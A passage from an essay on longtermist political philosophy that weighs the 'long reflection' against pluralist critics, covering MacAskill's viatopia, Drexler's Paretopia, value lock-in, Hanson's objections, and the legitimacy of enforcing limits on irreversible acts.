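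The second theorem says that a market can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if a government first transfers enough wealth. Ord observed that the outcome is then often due mostly to the transfer. Simon accepted this and said that taxes and redistribution had always been part of his proposal. He still claimed that existing institutions for correcting markets might cope with superintelligence, and that starting with them would be better than starting from scratch.

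This claim is reasonable for ordinary goods but weaker for the decisions that concern defenders of the long reflection. To tax the launch of a self-replicating probe correctly, a government would have to know how much harm the launch would do, and people disagree about that because they disagree about how the universe should be used. The future people who will live with the result also cannot bid yet.

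Markets also supply too little of what people value only slightly but in common. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on themselves a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on some moral cause. Nobody will give voluntarily, because a donor would lose 1 unit of value and gain 0.001. But if a law made everyone contribute a dollar, each would lose 1 and gain 1,000, so they would all vote for it. MacAskill and two colleagues call such causes moral public goods. Each person would do slightly better by escaping the tax while the others paid, so MacAskill thinks there is some reason to want a power that can enforce contributions, and he doubts that AI would make it unnecessary. People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the cause before anyone asked them to pay. Many liberals already accept some coercion in cases like this, where a purely voluntary system could leave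 everyone worse off by their own standards.

### Drexler's Paretopia

To agree on a path without force, people need a reason not to fight over it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argues that abundance could provide that reason. His 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. MacAskill, who calls the idea Paretopia, mentions it as one of the few attempts to think about what comes after superintelligence.

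Drexler assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources. If the total is fixed, a country that increases its share from 50% to 90% gains 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, and the other loses 1.61. If AI multiplies the total by a thousand, each country gains 6.91 from an equal division. If one country takes 90% instead, it gains 7.50, and the other still gains 5.30.

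Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.59 in both cases, so the logarithms alone do not make greed less tempting. Drexler recognises this and argues that people compare both outcomes with what they have now, which makes half of an enormous fortune look almost as good as nine-tenths of it. His argument about conflict is stronger. If a failed grab for 90% left a country where it started, it would have little to lose when resources were fixed. With the thousandfold expansion, it would lose the 6.91 it could have gained by sharing, so a grab is a bad bet if the chance of failure is more than about 8%.

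The argument works only if leaders understand the prospect beforehand. Drexler concedes that it also has less force for people who want status or power over others. It does not apply to people who can fulfill their goals only in proportion to their resources. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, or as many copies of themselves, would get 1.8 times as much from 90% of resources as from half.

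Paretopia is easier for a liberal to accept than viatopia, because each person judges the future by comparing it with their own present life. But on MacAskill's view, it could be far too modest. He thinks the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia, where our worst problems are solved and we have plenty of what we want, might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible future. A Paretopia that delighted everyone might therefore score well below 50.

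### Near-best by whose standard?

Such a verdict assumes that somebody's scale is the right one. MacAskill says that *Better Futures* does not depend on objective moral truth. Where he refers to the correct moral view, readers who reject such truths can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But people might reach different preferences this way, and then there would be several scales.

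Suppose a society has a 60% chance of a future that Ann's ideal self rates at 95 and Bob's rates at 20, and a 40% chance of one that Ann's rates at 10 and Bob's at 90. Its expected value is 61 by Ann's standard and 48 by Bob's. The society is a viatopia by her standard but not by his, although they agree about all the facts.

People who disagree morally could try to compromise by dividing the universe. Suppose each group in a society values resources in proportion to their amount, considers the other groups' uses worthless, and would rate a future where it had everything at 100. Two groups with equal shares would each rate the outcome at 50, which just passes the 50% test. Three groups with equal shares would each rate it at about 33, so the society would not be a viatopia by any group's standard, even if they all thought the division fair and nobody had coerced anybody. The test therefore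 becomes harder to pass as moral disagreement deepens, unless people's aims overlap or they can trade.

Groups with different values could sometimes trade very well. A commenter asked Cotton-Barratt whether good reflective governance would mean shutting civilization down until the universe had cooled, when the same energy would power more computation. He answered that people might agree to do this everywhere except in our own galaxy. Both sides could consider the result near-best, because those who wanted to maximise computation would give up only one galaxy out of billions, and those who wanted to go on living here would lose nothing they cared about. This trade works because one side wants relatively little. It would fail if both sides wanted every galaxy.

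A single standard might also favour variety. On MacAskill's "saturation view", published in April 2026, diversity is valuable in itself, so additional copies of the same kind of life add less and less. The best future would then contain many different experiences rather than endless repetitions of the best one. But on this view variety is valuable whether or not the people concerned want it. If a thousand free communities all chose the same way of life, a liberal would not object, but on the saturation view their uniformity would be a loss.

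MacAskill notes that piecemeal engineering is related to liberal neutrality, the ideal that the state should take no view of what is morally good. Viatopia is only partly neutral, because it leaves the destination open but scores a society by how likely it is to arrive somewhere good. A liberal could accept the conditions on MacAskill's list, add a wide distribution of power and drop the scoring. They would then lose a way to settle conflicts between the conditions, such as whether to delay a powerful AI that would cure diseases soon but leave people less time to decide what else it should do.

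## Would a long reflection protect the pluralism its critics want?

A liberal who drops MacAskill's scoring may still want many of the protections on his list. Defenders can build an answer to their critics on this, by arguing that anyone who cares about pluralism needs a few common limits to preserve it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Critics of the long reflection value diversity, open argument and self-government.
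2. Extinction, conquest by one power or the permanent lock-in of one set of values would end all three.
3. These dangers will not stay away by default.
4. A few common limits can keep them away, at less cost to pluralism than any alternative.
5. So critics have reason to support those limits.

The critics themselves hold the first premise, since Goldstein and Salib defend elections and markets, and Schliesser wants institutions that sustain cultural diversity. MacAskill holds the second and third. Hanson accepts part of the second, because he fears that a central power could freeze the world's values. MacAskill and Aird both rely on something like the fourth. MacAskill prefers narrow treaties to a world government, and Aird limits the prohibition to acts that might be major irreversible mistakes.

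Pluralists disagree about what they want to protect, which affects how serious the limits seem. Schliesser draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that people's basic interest is in never having to take part in ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own. Philosophical republicans want nobody to have uncontrolled power over anyone else, even if the holder never uses it. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, contrast this with the liberal view that freedom mainly means having options. A ban on three acts that hardly anyone could perform would remove very few options. But a republican would count the force that upheld the ban as a loss of freedom for everyone, unless the people subject to that force could control it.

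### Bumbling along

Two participants in the EA Forum's discussion of Hanson's post disagreed about the third premise. One saw no real alternative to humanity carrying on as it is. This participant wrote that people will "bumble along" if they survive as anything like autonomous individuals, and that grand schemes to engineer society will probably fail, or be incredibly dangerous if they work. They preferred a social movement with realistic goals, whose concerns could gradually become mainstream.

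A defender of the long reflection replied that people will not get to bumble along by default. They may all die, their descendants may compete until everyone lives at subsistence level, or they may end up in what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", a world that looks prosperous but where nobody has any welfare. People who want to keep bumbling along therefore have to act to make that possible, and the defender proposed the long reflection as a way to do so.

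The first participant agreed that helping humanity survive was worthwhile, but pointed out that the long reflection would begin only after people had dealt with most of the foreseeable risks, so it could not be the means of dealing with them. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend the reflection itself. Pluralism would survive because of existential security, which comes first, and the centuries of reflection that follow could at most help people keep it.

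Hanson doubts that lock-in is as likely as MacAskill thinks. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says values might stop changing either because a power with stable values takes over the world or because competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern a takeover, and they depend partly on the fact that an AI system need never die, since software can be copied exactly. Hanson replies that immortality does not keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and software decays too. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

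A reader of Schliesser's sixth post on the book made a similar point from experience. The reader lives in Wisconsin, where elections to the state legislature have little to do with what voters want, and found it easy to believe that a bad political system could be stable, but thought it implausible to extrapolate from that to a system that lasts forever.

The argument can still hold without "forever", but it is weaker. Suppose free periods last 2,000 years on average and tyrannies last 500 years before they decay. People would then live under tyranny a fifth of the time. Preventing this would do a lot of good, but a remedy could still do more harm than it prevented. Extinction, however, is permanent, so Hanson's doubts weaken the case for limits against lock-in much more than the case for limits against extinction.

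### The lock-in paradox

Preventing a more thorough lock-in of values seems to require locking in some institutions and ideas, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks a completely laissez-faire approach would fail because the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. A Happier World, which made a series of videos about the book, names reason, reflection and empathy among the values worth keeping, and calls this a paradox "we're happy to live with".

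The paradox is not a contradiction. A debating society can let its members defend any motion and still forbid the winners to expel the losers. That rule limits what the majority may do so that the debates can continue.

But the rule is not neutral either, because a community that believes it already has the truth loses something when others insist on keeping every question open. The book review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* notes that openness and flexibility are themselves controversial values, which later generations may regret. The reviewer still considers them the most prudent way to respect the autonomy of future people.

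The paradox also sets no limit on what may be locked in, since almost anyone who entrenches something can claim to be preventing something worse. The Qin rulers who conquered China in 221 BC and suppressed the rival schools of philosophy could have said they were ending centuries of war. A defender therefore needs a test for what to lock in. One possible test is to entrench a rule only if later generations would need it to change the other rules. Bans on conquest and on silencing critics would pass. MacAskill's suggested cap on national populations would probably fail, because later generations could change most other rules without it.

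Schliesser thinks history should make people wary of the whole enterprise. Most of MacAskill's examples of lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest, and Schliesser calls lock-in the project of "team evil", meaning imperialists, colonialists and religious monopolists. He hopes readers will conclude that joining "team lock-in" is a bad idea.

MacAskill could reply that he wants to stop anyone from locking in their values. In a passage that Schliesser quotes elsewhere, MacAskill says it would be even better to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, and to do so transparently. If everyone could see that nobody was going to lock in the world's values, nobody would need to neglect safety or use force to do it first.

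Some invented figures show how this might work. Two powers could each try to impose their values on the world. Each rates a plural world at 80, a world under its own values at 100, and a world that is dead or under its rival's values at 0. If either races, there is a 30% chance that everyone dies. A power that races alone has an expected score of 70. If both race, with equal chances of winning, each has an expected score of 35. Each does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will race is below about 22%. Inspections that kept both powers' estimates below that level would be enough, without an army that could defeat them both. But a power that rated a plural world below 70 would race whatever the inspectors reported.

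### When the enforcing body is the danger

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because the institution that guards against the other dangers might become a danger itself. Hanson expects this of any world government strong enough to run a broad reflection, but the worry also applies to narrower bodies. Schliesser quotes a paper on AI and lock-in that MacAskill cites. According to the paper, an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers founded it and gave it the power to defend itself.

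Schliesser uses the passage to argue that the danger is remote, since it presupposes something close to world peace. But the passage is more troubling for defenders of the long reflection, who want the great powers to reach just this kind of agreement. If the powers did, and gave the resulting body advanced AI and weapons, they would meet the paper's conditions for a permanent lock-in.

Barrett and Schmidt mention the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that AI-driven surveillance and life extension might let dictators hold power for a very long time. They also note that some people expect more centralized political authority to increase the risk of totalitarianism.

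The level of danger at which the limits start to do more harm than good depends on their benefits and drawbacks. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of permanently losing its pluralism without limits, and that limits would halve that chance. Suppose also that the enforcing body might become a permanent tyranny, which would be just as bad as the outcomes it is meant to prevent. The table gives the highest chance of tyranny that a pluralist should accept.

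| Share of pluralism that the limits cost even if all goes well | Highest acceptable chance that the enforcing body becomes a tyranny |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 12% | None: the limits are not worth having |

Broad limits are therefore bad for pluralism in two ways. They reduce pluralism more from the start, which lowers the acceptable chance of tyranny, and they need a more powerful body, which probably raises the actual chance.

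Some defenders would accept worse odds. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the forum thread about Hanson's post, one commenter worries that the reflection might never end, but prefers that to AI destroying humanity or a future full of suffering. If a permanent regime of this kind kept 30% of the value of a free world, the acceptable chance in the second row would rise from 5.8% to about 8.5%.

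Another commenter tried to set out the full ranking behind Hanson's preference for an unconstrained Age of Em over an eternal reflection. The commenter put extinction last, an eternal reflection just above it, and an Age of Em with some constraints but no reflection first. Hanson questioned the value of the constraints but didn't dispute that extinction ranks last. If the ranking is roughly right, even he has a reason to support limits that only prevent extinction, provided they don't also lead to an eternal reflection.

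Defenders can also reduce the danger by giving the enforcing body less power. Each country could police its own laboratories and launch sites, while international inspectors published what they found and commanded no troops. This would not stop a determined great power, but a would-be dictator who captured the international body would gain control only of its inspectors.

It would also help if powerful countries could make credible promises. Aldred asks how a country leading in AI could guarantee that it would share power and respect other countries' sovereignty after building superintelligence, and in 2024 he found no work on exactly this question. One idea on his reading list is that an AI might be able to prove how it will behave by revealing its source code, which no human leader can do. An enforcement system could then show that it is committed to preventing only three named acts. Aldred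 expects that building such a commitment into a model would be a difficult technical problem.

Somebody would still have to write the code and decide when to replace it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are not safe enough to build or oversee powerful AI, and that more time to think would not by itself make them safe enough. If that is correct, a published commitment protects people only until those in charge of it change it.

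### Which influences to keep out

A body that prevented catastrophes might also have to protect the reflection from influences that would spoil it. The forum user steven0461 thinks the idea fails here, because a regime would have to block the processes that distort people's values, such as existential disasters, without blocking those that improve them. Any intelligence that could tell the two apart, steven0461 argues, would already understand human values well enough to take many shortcuts to the final answer. It could simply calculate the result, which steven0461 calls a "Hard Reflection".

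The user gives the example of somebody who complains that it is unfair to have less influence just because they hate posting on Facebook. This is a reasonable moral argument about how the reflection should proceed, so the regime could correct for it. But if the regime corrected for every such argument, people would merely be acting out a conclusion it had mostly determined. If it did not, some undesirable trend could decide the long-term future.

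In his comment on Larks's post, Gloor lists many influences that a regime would have to judge. People's conclusions can depend on the order in which they hear arguments, the company they keep, and the way an AI assistant words its advice. Some arguments may persuade people only by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and feel as if they had been convinced of a new morality.

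Another forum user tried to save the long reflection by combining it with the calculation. In this proposal, an AI could run human civilization as something like a very detailed story whose characters were real people making their own decisions. The AI could predict with fairly little computation what they would eventually decide, and use that prediction to improve the story from the start. A liberal will probably find this worse than the problem it was meant to solve, because everyone would live inside a system whose operator could rewrite their circumstances.

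Anyone who wants only the shared limits has a simpler reply. An enforcing body can forbid releasing a deadly pathogen or invading a neighbour without having a theory of human values or interfering with Facebook. The objection therefore counts against ambitious schemes that filter arguments or ban manipulation, including some versions of Christiano's proposal, but hardly at all against a short list of forbidden acts. The drawback is that bad influences such as fashion and propaganda would continue to shape what people believed, and a civilization could remain free for a thousand years without getting any wiser.

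### Who may make the rules

Even a short list needs somebody with the right to impose it. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser complains that MacAskill never explains what gives him and like-minded people the authority to be "the philosophical legislators of much of the future". In his sixth post, Schliesser accepts that MacAskill has good intentions and proposes nothing illegal, but says that the "we" in MacAskill's book has no consent from the living and could not get any from people who do not exist yet.

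This objection is weak if it is only about writing a book. Benjamin Lay had no authority to abolish slavery, but he didn't need any to argue against it. The objection becomes serious once governments adopt the limits and enforce them.

Barrett and Schmidt describe three common theories of what gives a government the right to rule: the consent of the people it governs, laws it can justify to all reasonable people, or decisions made through a fair democratic procedure. They think many policies designed to benefit the distant future might fail these tests, because citizens do not generally consent to them, agree with them or vote for them.

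Some of the proposed limits would be easier to justify than others. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that governments may be able to justify to everyone their efforts against existential risks, since these risks also threaten people who are alive now. They cite a survey by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in which most legal professionals and laypeople said that the law could and should protect future people much more than it does. Governments could probably justify a ban on engineered plagues on this basis, but a ban on interstellar probes would be much harder to justify to someone who reasonably believes that spreading life is a duty.

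Defenders might answer that the stakes are too high for the usual standards to apply. Ross Mittiga argues that in an emergency a state may legitimately use powers that would be illegitimate in normal times, and that climate change may count as such an emergency. Barrett and Schmidt consider extending the argument to existential risk, but report that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They also warn that a perpetual state of emergency would invite abuses of power and the lock-in of bad values. This warning applies directly to the long reflection, because emergency powers kept for its full duration would last for centuries.

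Tyler John argues that a state must be legitimate from the point of view of future people as well as its present citizens, because it can coerce or dominate both. Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments do not rule over future people, who can repeal whatever laws they inherit. But future people cannot reverse an extinction or recall a fleet of probes, so Beckman's reason does not apply when governments permit irreversible acts like these. A pluralist could use this exception to argue for limits on such acts, though it also counts against any limit that later generations could not repeal.

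A democracy could impose the limits and decide when to lift them, but Barrett and Schmidt discuss reasons for doubt. John Halstead argues that nearly all the major theories of democracy imply that, when the moral stakes are very high, people should use whatever procedure gives better results. His argument would justify a council of guardians only if the council did better than voters, and the limited evidence suggests that democracies do better. Existing authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. The only systematic attempt that Barrett and Schmidt know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This is useful evidence about present-day countries, but it can't show how any institution would perform over a thousand years.

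The other doubt is whether ordinary voters are competent to decide. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 1,001 voters who each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, this falls to about 26%. Questions about the distant future may be so hard that ordinary voters are more likely to be wrong than right, which would favour experts. But Barrett and Schmidt point out that experts may be hardly any better, in which case it would be wiser to rely on a large and varied crowd. It seems more likely that experts would be hardly any better on a question such as whether to settle another galaxy, since nobody has any experience of that.

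### Opponents and defectors

Even legitimate limits would have opponents. Yannick Muehlhaeuser's *Investigating the Long Reflection* (2023) has one section on who will oppose the long reflection and another on how to coordinate it. Aldred recommends both in the part of his reading list about "opposers and defectors".

The enforcing body should treat opponents, who argue that people should launch probes, differently from defectors, who build them. Silencing opponents would destroy the open argument the body was supposed to protect, so they must be free to publish, form parties and win votes to repeal the limits. The body needs to stop only the defectors. The distinction becomes unclear when words are dangerous in themselves, as with instructions for making a pathogen that could kill everyone. Even a very narrow regime would have to restrict some speech of that kind.

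Schliesser expects strong resistance. He says MacAskill has no theory of how to deal with people who disagree deeply and permanently about ends and means, and that people become indignant when they feel unseen. He thinks many people's consciences will rebel at some of the ends MacAskill favours, and gives MacAskill's views on human enhancement as an example. He also finds it odd that the book seems never to mention conscience, although Lay appealed to it.

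Narrow limits do fairly well, however, by the standard that Schliesser borrows from Kukathas. They forbid a few acts and seldom require anyone to take part in anything. A pacifist who objected to paying for the inspectors could pay for a hospital instead. But a sect that felt obliged to send life to other stars could not be exempted, and its members would have to live with what they saw as a grave failure of duty. A programme to enhance everyone's children would violate many more consciences, so the same standard is a reason to keep such projects out of the common rules.

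No concession will satisfy everybody. Aldred's list includes an essay by David Althaus on malevolence and ideological fanaticism, which may resist a long reflection. People with these traits might want to destroy others' freedom for its own sake, and an enforcing body could only try to keep them from getting the weapons to do it.

A country that refused to join would be a greater problem than a lone fanatic, because a war to make it comply could cause the catastrophe that the limits were meant to prevent. Members could offer it trade and a share of new technology, and threaten force only if it came close to one of the forbidden acts. One participant in the EA Forum's discussion thought governments might coordinate on something similar after a global catastrophe caused by AI had changed their minds. In that scenario, they would extend a moratorium on the most powerful AI for decades until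 they reached a consensus. Agreement would then be easier, but frightened governments would be more likely to grant the lasting emergency powers that Barrett and Schmidt warn about.

### Protection without a common search

Accepting the whole argument would commit a critic to supporting the limits, but not to joining a search for the best future. Defenders of the long reflection usually want both. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people should spend a lot of time working out "what's actually morally right", so that the right values guide the future instead of whichever ones happened to win.

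*For A Deep Reflection* explains why this seems so important by comparing totalism, which values a population by its total welfare, with critical-level views, which count only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If a trillion people each had a welfare of 0.5 and the threshold were 1, totalists would value this world at plus 500 billion and critical-level theorists at minus 500 billion. Filling the universe with such people could therefore be very good or very bad, and a civilization would have to do philosophy to find out which.

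The essay also argues that people who doubt that reflection improves decisions should want less of it than there is now, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity already did exactly the right amount. A pluralist can reply that the right amount depends on who is reflecting and about what. A couple deciding whether to have children might benefit from more thought without benefiting from a plan for the world's population.

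Defenders need further premises to justify a common search as well as protection. They have to show that one kind of future is best, or at least that people would converge on one after enough thought, and that people could recognise it. They also have to show that the answer should determine what dissenters do with their share of the universe. A pluralist can reject any of these premises and still want protection from plagues and conquerors.

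One reader of the essay took much the same view as Larks, that reflection should accompany expansion and not greatly delay it. The reader argued that any step in a chain of reasoning may be mistaken, so people who reason for too long without testing their ideas against the world are likely to go badly wrong. If each step were 95% reliable, a chain of twenty steps would be sound only about 36% of the time.

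The difference between the two conclusions matters most for interstellar probes. If the first group to launch could claim everything within reach, every other group would lose its chance to live by its own values there, much as if it had been conquered. Pluralism would then support a delay. But suppose a group wanted only one galaxy out of billions, to fill with something most philosophers considered worthless. Someone searching for the best future would regret the waste and worry that thousands of other groups might follow. A pluralist would not object as long as the settlers went willingly, their children could leave, and the other galaxies remained open. For the pluralist, a limit on how much any one group may claim could replace the delay, and people could set off before anyone knew the best use of a galaxy.
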